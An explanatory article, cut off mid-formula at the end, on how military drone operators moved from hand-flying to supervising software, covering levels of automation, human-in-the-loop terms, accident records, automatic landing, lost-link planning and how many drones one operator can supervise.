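# Human supervisory control of military drones: from flying the aircraft to approving or denying machine decisions

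## Direct control, supervisory control and the kinds of human oversight

In supervisory control of a military drone, a person sets the aircraft's goals, watches software carry them out and steps in from time to time. Under direct control, a person steers the aircraft continuously over a data link, usually with stick, rudder and throttle. Over several decades, drone operators have moved from steering towards supervising. In many systems today, the software also proposes actions, sometimes including strikes, and the operator approves or denies them.

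Suppose a drone has to fly to a river crossing 80 kilometres away, find a missile launcher that may be hidden there, and destroy it.

Flying this mission by hand keeps a pilot busy from takeoff to landing. The pilot takes off using the picture from a nose camera, holds height and heading with the stick, corrects for gusts, and plans a turn to keep the aircraft clear of an air defence battery. A second crew member steers another camera, searches the trees along the bank, and spots the launcher. The two agree on what it is, one of them fires, and the pilot flies the aircraft home and lands it.

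Under supervisory control, one operator sets up the same mission with a few clicks on a map, marking the crossing, drawing a keep-out zone around the air defence battery and setting an altitude. Software computes the route and flies the aircraft from takeoff. When a gust tips a wing, the autopilot levels it, and the operator may not notice. Over the crossing, image-recognition software draws a box around a shape under the trees, labels it a launcher and proposes a strike. The operator looks at the picture and approves or denies the strike.

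### Three nested loops

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, sorts the operator's work into control loops. In a control loop, a person or a computer compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, corrects the difference, and starts again. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes three such loops, one inside another.

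Flight control is the innermost loop. It keeps the aircraft stable, and a human who does it relies more on trained reflex than on thought. The next loop is navigation, which means following a route, reaching a target on time, and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is managing the mission and the payload, which consists of the cameras, other sensors and weapons that the aircraft carries. This requires working out what the sensors show and deciding what to do about it. Cummings and her co-authors thought in 2007 that automation generally could not supply the judgment needed. Software that labels launchers now does part of this work.

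They also use a dashed line to show monitoring of the health of the aircraft's systems, because a busy operator checks them only now and then.

The nesting matters because a failure at an inner level also disrupts the levels outside it. If the aircraft stalls, for example, the operator can't use it to search a river bank. Operators must therefore put flight control first, and those who fly by hand have little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, an American surveillance and strike drone, to operators who failed to maintain that order of priority.

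"Unmanned" means only that nobody sits in the aircraft. Designers have made very different choices about which control tasks to leave to a human on the ground. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, a chapter of a 1996 US Air Force study, compared the drones of the day and found few similarities. The developers of one, DarkStar, aimed to automate everything from taxiing onwards, while Predator needed a human to take off and land. Some designers assumed a trained pilot would be at the controls, and others pictured something like a truck that any soldier could drive.

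The division can also vary within one flight. Olson and Wuennenberg point out in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* that an aircraft may report its position automatically while its operator avoids collisions by hand. Whether a human controls a drone must therefore be answered separately for each loop and each task.

### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard definition of supervisory control: a human operator intermittently gives commands to, and receives feedback from, a computer connected to the process the operator wants to control. Sheridan's model has two computers in sequence. The first displays information to the operator and accepts instructions such as a waypoint or an airspeed. The second carries out those instructions by adjusting the engine and control surfaces.

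Sheridan gives the supervisor five jobs, and the river mission involves all of them. The operator plans by deciding that the route must go round the air defence battery, and teaches by entering the forbidden zone into the software. The operator then monitors the flight, and intervenes by redrawing the route or denying the strike. The operator learns if they remember next time that the software tends to mistake fuel tankers for launchers.

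Supervisors and pilots also need different information. A pilot relies on attitude (the tilt of the aircraft) and airspeed, but Olson and Wuennenberg argue that these may matter less to a supervisor than knowing which mode the automation is in, what goal it is pursuing and how. They write that when an operator moves from piloting to supervising, the aircraft takes longer to respond to commands and the operator tends to lose track of what the system is doing. In their introduction to a NATO research group's report on the subject, Draper and van Breda add that once vehicles can make some decisions that nobody planned in advance, the operator has to judge quickly whether each decision was a good one and how it affects the rest of the mission.

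The border between direct and supervisory control is not sharp. Olson and Wuennenberg use Predator as their example of an aircraft that a human flies with stick and rudder. Cummings and her co-authors wrote that every drone in the US inventory, including Predator, operated at some level of supervisory control. These descriptions can both be accurate, because an operator may hand-fly a landing and leave the cruise to an autopilot. The meaning of "supervise" also varies. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses it for monitoring the health of the aircraft and uses "control" for managing the mission and payload, which is much more demanding.

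### Ten levels and four stages

If supervision comes in degrees, it needs a scale. The one that most later writers borrow comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea. Their original table was long, and what circulates is a condensed version close to this:

| Level | What the computer does | Usual name for the arrangement |
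|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time | Management by exception |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | |
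| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program selects that | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Full autonomy |

Level 5 is the first level at which the machine requests approval before acting. At level 6 it acts unless someone stops it. The two may look almost the same on the screen, with a proposed strike, a picture and a button. The difference matters when the operator does nothing, perhaps because another aircraft needs attention or because jamming has cut the link. In that case, a level 6 system fires its missile at the target launcher, while a level 5 system does not.

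Cummings and colleagues reduce the scale to six steps. They combine levels 4 and 5 as management by consent, and group levels 7 to 10 because the human can take no action at those levels.

A single number describes only how the system reaches a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the supervised river mission, software points the camera and labels the shape under the trees, so the first two stages are heavily automated. The choice to strike is at level 5, where the system waits for a human. The missile then guides itself, so the fourth stage is automated too.

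"Level 5" accurately describes the operator's choice, but it would be misleading as a description of almost everything else in the system. Software selects the picture, finds a shape in it and labels that shape before the operator approves or denies a strike. Another crew might search the video themselves and use the computer only to recommend which aircraft should attack. That recommendation would also be at level 5, but the crew would know far more about the target.

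### Consent, exception and "the loop"

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and does nothing until a human approves it. Under management by exception, it announces an action and goes ahead unless a human vetoes it in time. Public debate about weapons mostly uses different terms. A human is *in the loop* if the machine needs that person's authorization for each action, as in management by consent, and *on the loop* if the person watches and can stop it, as in management by exception. When nobody can intervene, the human is *out of the loop*.

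That is the tidy version. Actual usage departs from it in several places, and some of the departures change who decides.

"Exception" has two meanings. Olson and Wuennenberg take their definition from a scale by the aviation researcher Charles Billings and illustrate it with an aircraft about to collide with another. Under consent, the aircraft requests permission before it swerves, and the operator must have enough time and information to decide meaningfully. Under exception, the aircraft swerves and the operator can intervene afterwards, which is nearer to level 7 than to level 6. The difference is tolerable for a swerve because the operator can steer back, but objecting after a weapon has been launched helps only if the missile can still turn away or abort.

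Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training aid produced with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and works out the interception. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* makes a related distinction between the loop in which people write the firing rules and the loop in which a weapon executes them, so a person can have full command of the rules without taking part in any particular shot.

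Writers also disagree about how much a human in the loop has to do. The British training aid defines the term as requiring human input at every stage. A looser definition, in an article from the online journal Just Security, requires only that the machine perform a function for a while, then stop and wait for a person before continuing.

The Pentagon mostly avoids the "loop" terms and speaks of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised with "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The match with "in the loop" is loose because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, the weapon may then run largely without supervision and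 determine for itself how and when to attack. A "group" can also be a whole formation of tanks, so one human choice may cover many separate engagements.

Labels can also differ from practice. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call to engage or abort, which is a human in the loop. Accounts of Patriot, the American air defence missile system, also conflict. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes a system that by design needs a human to press "Confirm" before it fires. Cummings and her co-authors describe Patriot batteries in Iraq operating by exception, with a short period for a veto. Both accounts could be right if a battery can run in more than one mode, in which case naming the system does not specify the kind of human control.

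The kinds of human oversight can mostly be told apart by which action the human is supposed to decide and what happens to that action if the human does nothing.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A supervisor who has to accept or reject advice can go wrong in two opposite directions.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a school bus that the software labels a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine failed to flag it, such as a launcher in plain view at the edge of the picture with no box round it. Requiring the operator's approval does not prevent errors of omission, because the software has proposed nothing for the operator to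 deny.

*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been right. For example, the software correctly labels a launcher, but the operator distrusts the software, perhaps after seeing it fail the day before, and the launcher gets away.

A single bad decision does not show that an operator trusts the software too much or too little. Suppose the software labels 95 of 100 shapes correctly, and an operator working alone from the same pictures labels 80 correctly. If accuracy is all that matters, accepting every label is the sensible policy, even though the operator will sometimes approve a wrong one. It becomes bias when the operator keeps accepting every label after snow has cut the software's accuracy to 60 in 100.

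Mistakes also differ in severity. Striking a bus is far worse than letting a launcher escape, so an operator may have good reason to deny a strike even when the software rates it as more likely right than wrong. Someone who counted only correct and incorrect answers could mistake that caution for aversion to the software.

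## How flying passed from the pilot's hands to software

Engineers began automating the two inner loops, flight control and navigation, long before software proposed strikes, but they automated some drones more fully than others. Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that first flew in 1998, could taxi, take off, follow its route and land without anyone steering it by hand. In 2021, Air Force crews were still manually landing the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

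### Radio-control boxes beside the runway

The simplest way to fly an aircraft from the ground is by sight. Two American surveillance drones, the Army's Hunter and the Pioneer of the Navy and Marine Corps, were flown this way by an *external pilot*, who stood by the runway with a control box much like a hobbyist's, using joysticks that directly moved the control surfaces. After the climb, the external pilot handed the aircraft to an *internal pilot* in a ground control station, who set the Hunter's altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs and left the autopilot to hold them. The external pilot took over again for the landing, so each Hunter flight went from direct control to supervisory control and back.

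The box is hardest to use during landing. The stick steers relative to the aircraft, so pushing it right sends the aircraft to the pilot's right as it flies away, but to the pilot's left as it comes back to the runway. The pilot has to reverse every sideways correction close to the ground, with little time to undo a mistake. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2006) writes that this reversal was probably the main reason external pilots had trouble.

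The accident record fits that explanation. Of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors, 47% happened during landing, and another 20% involved a mistake by the external pilot at takeoff. Of the Pioneer accidents that involved human factors, 68% came from the external pilot's difficulties in landing. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) provides raw counts from military records, which put these percentages in proportion. The counts also include the Shadow, a smaller Army drone with an automatic landing system.

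| Aircraft | Who or what landed it | All accidents | Involving human factors | Pilot's landing errors | Pilot's takeoff errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 68 | 46 | 7 |
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Predator | Internal pilot, by camera | 12 | 8 | 1 | None listed |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 5 | None listed | None listed |

Landing errors by external pilots made up about a fifth of all accidents on both the Pioneer and the Hunter. Mechanical and electrical failures were more common and were involved in half of the Hunter's accidents and 65% of the Pioneer's. The rows are not directly comparable because the Predator's row covers only the costliest class of accident, and many other entries were one-sentence summaries that Williams had to classify partly by judgment.

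Williams describes three replacements for the external pilot's control box that Quigley, Goodrich and Beard tested in 2004. One was a small model aircraft that the pilot tilted by hand, and the real aircraft copied its attitude. Pilots responded fastest with the model, but it did not fix the control reversal. A display drawn from a viewpoint behind the aircraft fixed the reversal but forced the pilot to keep refocusing between screen and sky. Voice commands such as "go north" also fixed it, but they were slower and less reliable. Most designers eventually got rid of the external pilot instead.

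They had another reason to. Almost every system Williams examined had suffered mishaps when one controller passed the aircraft to another. In one Hunter crash, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to turn it back on. The external pilot flew the takeoff by hand, so he had no reason to notice. The internal pilot then took over with knobs that worked only through the autopilot, did not see that the aircraft was descending, and could not save it. No display showed whether the autopilot was on.

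### Hand-flying through a camera

An internal pilot doesn't have the problem of reversed controls, because the aircraft's camera faces forward. The Predator's pilot sat in a ground station with a joystick, rudder pedals and a forward view, and flew much as a pilot would in a cockpit. Williams notes that a pilot there still lacks timely feedback, a good picture, a wide field of view and most of the sensations of flight.

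Delay makes steering unstable. A pilot who sees a wing drop pushes the stick, sees no response yet, and pushes further. By the time the first correction shows on the screen, the pilot has overcorrected and has to steer back the other way. Engineers cannot remove all of the delay from a satellite link. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second, and the picture of the result takes just as long to return.

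The Predator's camera showed a 30-degree field of view. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* reports that Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing launched and landed Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared it to looking through a soda straw. Walsh also said that a Predator returning low on fuel was so light that landing it in a crosswind was almost like flying a paper aeroplane. The narrow view made crosswind landings harder still. To track straight at 70 knots through a 20-knot crosswind, an aircraft has to point its nose about 17 degrees into the wind, which alone would push the runway out of a fixed picture that extends only 15 degrees to each side.

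A pilot on board feels a sudden drop through the seat and hears the engine's sound change. For a pilot on the ground, these changes appear as numbers on a screen, which the pilot has to remember to check.

The Predator had an autopilot, but its design caused problems. Williams summarizes a review by Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force officer, who found that the pilot's main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the stick did nothing. Turning it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average, long enough for a Predator at cruising speed to travel 250 metres. Another critic noticed that the key sequence for the aircraft's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting its engine. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight.

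Blaming such accidents on the pilot or on the machine is partly subjective, because the pilot pressed the wrong key but someone else chose where to put it.

### Directing an aircraft with a mouse

By 2015 the Air Force was calling the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk "remotely piloted aircraft". The label suited the Predator and Reaper, which pilots flew by stick and rudder. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the label as less clear for Global Hawk, because a person directed it with a keyboard and mouse.

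In the aircraft's early years, the crew did even less of the flying. They programmed every part of the flight before takeoff, then monitored the aircraft and ran its sensors. According to a February 2000 accident report quoted by Williams, negotiations over the mission, targets and routes began up to 270 days before a flight, and mission planners joined 90 days before. Once the targets were settled, writing and checking the plan took three to five weeks, including ten days for validation.

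Planners made most of the decisions about a flight weeks ahead, and the crew watching it mainly had to notice whether something was going wrong. Global Hawk's status reports made this hard. Tvaryanas found that they came in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use, and gave no trends. A crew that decoded a temperature reading still could not tell from it that the temperature had been climbing for an hour.

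### The dispute over Predator landings

The Army took a different approach from the Air Force and automated the landing of much simpler aircraft. A launcher threw the Shadow into the air, and a radar-based system landed it. According to Route Fifty, an antenna on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft and measures its direction and elevation. Software compares the aircraft's position with the correct slope down to the runway and sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep it on that slope. If a gust pushes the aircraft outside set limits, the software aborts the landing and sends it around to try again.

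In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, publicly criticized the Air Force for not fitting its Predators with something similar. *No Robot in the Loop Here!*, Christian's post on the blog DefenseTech, reported figures from Young's spokesman. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. The spokesman attributed 36% of those losses to human error and said many of them stemmed from ground station problems. About 15% occurred during landing.

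These percentages come to about 23 aircraft lost through human error and about ten lost while landing. Christian reports that Young had spoken of dozens of avoidable crashes, but on the spokesman's figures, a landing system that never failed would have saved about ten aircraft in fifteen years, and fewer if mechanical failure caused some of those ten losses. The system would still have been worth having, because each aircraft cost $2.4 million without its sensors.

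Christian went further and saw no reason for pilots to land drones from Nevada, but the Air Force already avoided most such landings because of the satellite delay. Crews in Nevada flew the missions by satellite, then handed the aircraft back to a team at Kandahar, who landed it over a local radio link. This required an extra handover and a second crew near the war.

Comparing the Air Force with the Army by the share of the fleet lost is not a fair test of how well each service ran its drones. The figure of a third doesn't account for how much those aircraft flew. In *Birds of Prey*, Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) reviewed 30 serious Predator mishaps and found that annual flying had grown from under 3,000 hours in 1997 to almost 60,000 in 2006. Losses rose over the same years, but the rate per flying hour fell by more than half. They also cite accident rates up to 2003 of 334 per 100,000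 flying hours for the Pioneer, 55 for the Army's Hunter and 32 for the Air Force's Predator. By that measure, the Air Force was doing better than the Army. The Predator's early rates were also similar to those of the F-16 fighter at the same age, though by then the Air Force as a whole was losing fewer than about two aircraft per 100,000 hours.

But the Hunter is the wrong aircraft for testing Young's argument, since an external pilot landed it. A proper test would compare the Predator's failures per landing with those of the Shadow or the Sky Warrior, the Army's Predator variant. The Shadow stayed within radio range of its control station. It cost $325,000, so losing one might not reach the $1 million threshold for a Class A accident. Army rules also put any destroyed aircraft in Class A, but the Army had long classified its drones as vehicles, so that rule may not have covered them. The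 Sky Warrior is the better match because it flew far away by satellite, as the Predator did, and landed automatically, though in 2009 it had a much shorter history.

The Army's system also had faults. In Williams's count, six of the Shadow's 24 accidents involved failures of the landing system, more than involved human factors. Five years later, Russ Walker, an executive at the company that made the Shadow, told Route Fifty that the drone had flown over 100,000 missions with very few landing accidents caused by the system. Walker had an interest in saying so, but the accounts are compatible, because a failure that is rare over many landings can still account for a quarter of a small number of accidents.

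The 36% figure for human error deserves less weight than it received. Nullmeyer and colleagues found a Pentagon study that attributed 16% of Predator failures to human error, while Williams had found human factors in 67% of Predator mishaps. Some analysts counted only the costliest accidents, and others included cheaper ones. The estimates also depended on the period studied. Investigators blamed equipment for nine of the first fifteen serious mishaps but only one of the next fifteen, when they blamed operators for twelve. This shift came as the hardware improved and the Air Force rushed new crews into service.

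Young was therefore right that software could land drones and that pilots were crashing some of them, but the loss figures did not show that the Army's approach was safer overall. Walsh, at Kandahar, drew a different lesson from the same accidents, saying that flying was easier with a stick and rudder than with a keyboard.

### Automatic landing reaches the Reaper

The Air Force eventually automated the Reaper's takeoffs and landings. A Reaper first landed automatically in 2018. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*, developers finished testing the system in October 2020. They tried it at higher weights, with the control link cut, and in heavy crosswinds, which Walsh had complained about eleven years earlier.

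Operational test pilots first tried automatic takeoff and landing in February 2021, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Rio Rosado (2021), in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, describes the pilot's remaining task as activating a planned flight profile and monitoring it. Somebody still has to design the profile. Mountains surround Creech, so a project officer worked with the manufacturer on a landing pattern that would keep the aircraft clear of them, which a pilot landing by hand would have done by sight.

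Two years later the Air Force was teaching the method to beginners. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports on a July exercise in which student crews landed two Reapers in North Dakota using only satellite control. All students in the programme qualified on automatic takeoff and landing in a simulator, and most would qualify in live flight later, at their squadrons. The Air Force still required a human crew to ensure safe flight.

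Young had argued for automatic landing in order to save aircraft. By the time it arrived, the Air Force mostly cited savings in people and cargo. A Reaper deployment used to need about 55 maintainers, along with ground stations and other equipment, but the exercise used ten maintainers and a small load of gear. Satellite delay no longer matters much when the aircraft steers itself, so the separate landing crew doesn't have to deploy near the runway, which eliminates one handover.

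### Mistakes in the plan

Automation meant that pilots no longer had to reverse their stick inputs when the aircraft flew toward them, or steer by the narrow view from its camera. It also created new opportunities for human error, mostly earlier and further from the aircraft.

One Global Hawk tried to taxi at 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). It had developed a problem with the temperature of its electronics and landed safely at an alternate airport, as its plan provided. The crew then commanded it to taxi without knowing what speed the plan contained. Williams traces the speed to a rule in the planning software. Whenever two successive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a certain amount, the software set the speed between them to 155 knots, the aircraft's speed in descent. This was sensible in the air, but the programmers had not foreseen that two waypoints on the ground could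 differ by that much as well, as they did at this airport. The aircraft accelerated until it could not make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear.

Williams called this a software bug in 2004 but wrote in 2006 that the software had performed as designed. The second description is more useful because the computer and the aircraft both carried out the rule exactly. Ten days of validation had not caught the instruction. A human pilot would have found it absurd, and the crew might have too if anything on their screens had drawn attention to it.

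In November 2000, a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, crashed after a ground handler damaged its antennas while moving it. The damage corrupted the signal from its radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and the altimeter read two feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet (about 150 metres). When the crew sent the command to land, the helicopter descended two feet, to 498. The altimeter reading now indicated that it was on the ground, so the control software shut down the engine, as it was programmed to do after landing.

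Each step was correct given the one before it. Switching off the engine after touchdown is good practice, and the command to land was ordinary. But the designers had let a single faulty height measurement trigger an irreversible action without checking it against another source. The accident also makes it harder to divide blame between humans and machines, because the human error happened on the ground and wasn't made by anyone controlling the flight.

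In two Shadow crashes, software carried a mistake from one aircraft to the next. After a failure of the automatic landing system damaged the first Shadow, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's damaged antenna never received it. The command stayed in the ground station's software, awaiting an acknowledgement. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its way in to land, it transmitted the waiting command, and that aircraft's engine stopped. The crew had skipped checklist steps, but their display also did not clearly show that the command was still active.

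Williams proposes keeping pilots better informed of what the aircraft will do next so that they can step in, but this works only if their controls allow it. In 2003 Helios, an experimental unmanned aircraft that could stay very high for long periods, flew into turbulence and broke apart. Its pilot had only autopilot-style controls, with no way to steady the aircraft directly and no warning that it was about to go out of control.

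### Planning for a broken link

Supervisors also have to plan for losing their connection to the aircraft. An unmanned aircraft carries a *lost-link plan*, a set of instructions that it follows when this happens. It may turn, descend, or fly to a holding area and wait. *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) describes the work this planning involves. Houston Cantwell, an American brigadier general and former F-16 pilot, commanded the NATO force that flies the RQ-4D, a version of Global Hawk.

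The crew must update the lost-link plan throughout the flight, because instructions that were safe at takeoff can later cause the loss of the aircraft. Cantwell gives the example of an aircraft with orders to hold for three hours and then return. If the link breaks when it has only two hours of fuel left, it will circle until it runs out. The plan can also become unsafe if a storm moves into the holding area or an enemy brings up a missile battery. An operator who forgets to update the plan sees no effect until the link fails, when it is too late to change it.

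Near a border, backup links can increase the risk that a drone crosses it. The RQ-4D flies at about 350 knots, nearly 11 kilometres a minute, and often needs a turning radius of more than five miles. When the main link fails, the aircraft stays on the last course the pilot gave it while it tries the backups, and that course may lead into another country. Cantwell's remedy is to switch off the backup links, so that if the main link fails, the aircraft goes straight to its lost-link plan, in this case an immediate turn away from the border. The crew give up some chance of staying in contact, but they know what the aircraft will do.

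A lost-link plan is also useless if the aircraft does not start following it. Route Fifty reports that in September 2009 the Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and had to shoot it down after it failed to enter its failsafe mode.

Cantwell also describes when pilots disable the RQ-4D's automatic go-around. The aircraft lands itself, but if its computer detects a doubtful navigation solution, a poor approach angle or unbalanced fuel, it breaks off the landing and climbs away for another attempt. This is usually the safe choice, but when ice is forming on the aircraft during descent, climbing away means going back up into the ice and perhaps holding there, so a slightly imperfect landing is safer. The pilot therefore inhibits the automatic go-around but can still command one by hand.

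The computer is better than a human at landing, particularly in crosswinds and poor visibility, but human supervision is still useful because the pilot knows a fact that the go-around logic leaves out. Engineers could give the aircraft more sensors and rules, and Cantwell says they could make it respect borders and avoid missile sites. Each addition costs millions of dollars, partly because regulators have to certify the result as airworthy. "Keeping a human in the loop is often less expensive," Cantwell writes.

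### Uncrewed fighters without a stick

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force chose two designs for production, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, and ultimately wants 1,000 aircraft, according to the Military Officers Association of America's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

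Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype first flew on October 31, 2025. In an announcement reproduced in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, the company said that no one was flying it behind the scenes with a stick and throttle. The aircraft follows a mission plan, manages its own controls and engine, and returns to land at the push of a button while an operator watches "on the loop". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* noted that the Air Force released few details about what the aircraft did or for how long. "Semi-autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flies, whereas in Pentagon weapons policy it describes who selects the targets.

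The ground equipment has shrunk to a rugged laptop. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026) describes trials in which airmen used one to upload mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and give the aircraft new tasks in flight. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's commander stressed that ordinary operators, not engineers or test pilots, ran every sortie. The laptop requires little of the kind of skill that a Hunter's external pilot had to develop through long practice with a reversed stick.

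But it leaves the operator dependent on the autopilot. On April 6, 2026, General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff because its autopilot failed, and the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to a miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, so wrong values can make it correct too much or too little. As with the 155-knot taxi, the cause was a wrong value in the software, this time in the innermost control loop. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

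Designers now put the loops in separate programs, sometimes from different companies. Aerospace America describes a flight in February 2026 in which Anduril's flight software took the YFQ-44A to a test area over Florida. Hivemind, a program from Shield AI, then took control and flew a series of test tasks. Anduril's own mission software flew the same tasks next. That month General Atomics also flew the YFQ-42A with mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace. Military Times (2026) reports that an operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours. Mission software can thus change in mid-flight without disturbing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air, but an operator has to know which program is running to predict what the aircraft will do next.

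Weapons remain under tighter human control than flight. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command emphasized that the weapon's release remained under human oversight. That wording could mean that a person approved the shot in advance or that a person had a chance to veto it.

The operator may eventually sit in another aircraft. In October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, over a Nevada range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Newer drones flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters' pilots did not control them. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of these newer drones, a YFQ-44A, for the first time. The pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives",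 which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026).

In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several of these aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The October demonstration had involved one drone, whose supervisor was also flying a fighter.

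## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to supervise several drones mainly because they are short of crews. A Predator patrol lasted 24 hours and needed a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator throughout, so each patrol took several shifts of all three. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis from the Air Force's graduate school, puts the growth in Predator and Reaper patrols between 2004 and 2009 at 660%. Air Force planners looked to automation for a "leaner" force in the *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reported that the service still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its own targets.

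McGrogan and Schneider simulated how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need if each one flew more Predators. Giving each pilot two aircraft cut the number of pilots needed by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. These savings were smaller than the 50%, 67% and 75% that simple division would give, because a pilot whose mission became eventful went back to flying one aircraft. Each aircraft also kept its own sensor operator and intelligence coordinator, so assigning four Predators to one pilot would reduce the people on duty only from twelve to nine.

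The more aircraft a pilot supervises, the less attention each one gets. A pilot with four aircraft can give each one an average of at most 15 minutes per hour. Whether that is enough depends on how long an aircraft can operate unattended and how much help it needs afterwards.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can control at once. Researchers calculated it for ground robots, using a formula that others later applied to drones. The formula combines *neglect time*, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably while the operator ignores it, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level.

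Suppose a surveillance drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs a new area, and the operator takes 15 seconds to check its picture and assign one. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 90 seconds free, which is enough for six more at 15 seconds each. By then the first drone needs attention again. The operator can therefore handle seven:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

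The division gives the number of other drones the operator can attend to in the free time, and the 1 stands for the drone the operator has just dealt with.

No real operator would reach the ideal of seven drones. The drones would have to be identical, do unrelated jobs and need help in turn without ever overlapping, and the operator would have to work every second of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, each drone needs 15 seconds of attention out of every 105, so five drones would already keep the operator busy 71% of the time.

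### Time spent waiting for a human

In practice, two drones may need help at the same moment, or one may go wrong without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore extended the formula to include the time a drone in trouble spends waiting for its operator.

They distinguish three kinds of waiting. An aircraft waits during the *interaction*, while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do. It waits in a *queue* if the operator is busy with another aircraft. It also waits because of *lost situation awareness* if the operator doesn't realize that it needs help. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

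The interaction wait is already part of interaction time. The other two go into the bottom of the fraction, each added up over all the times it occurs:

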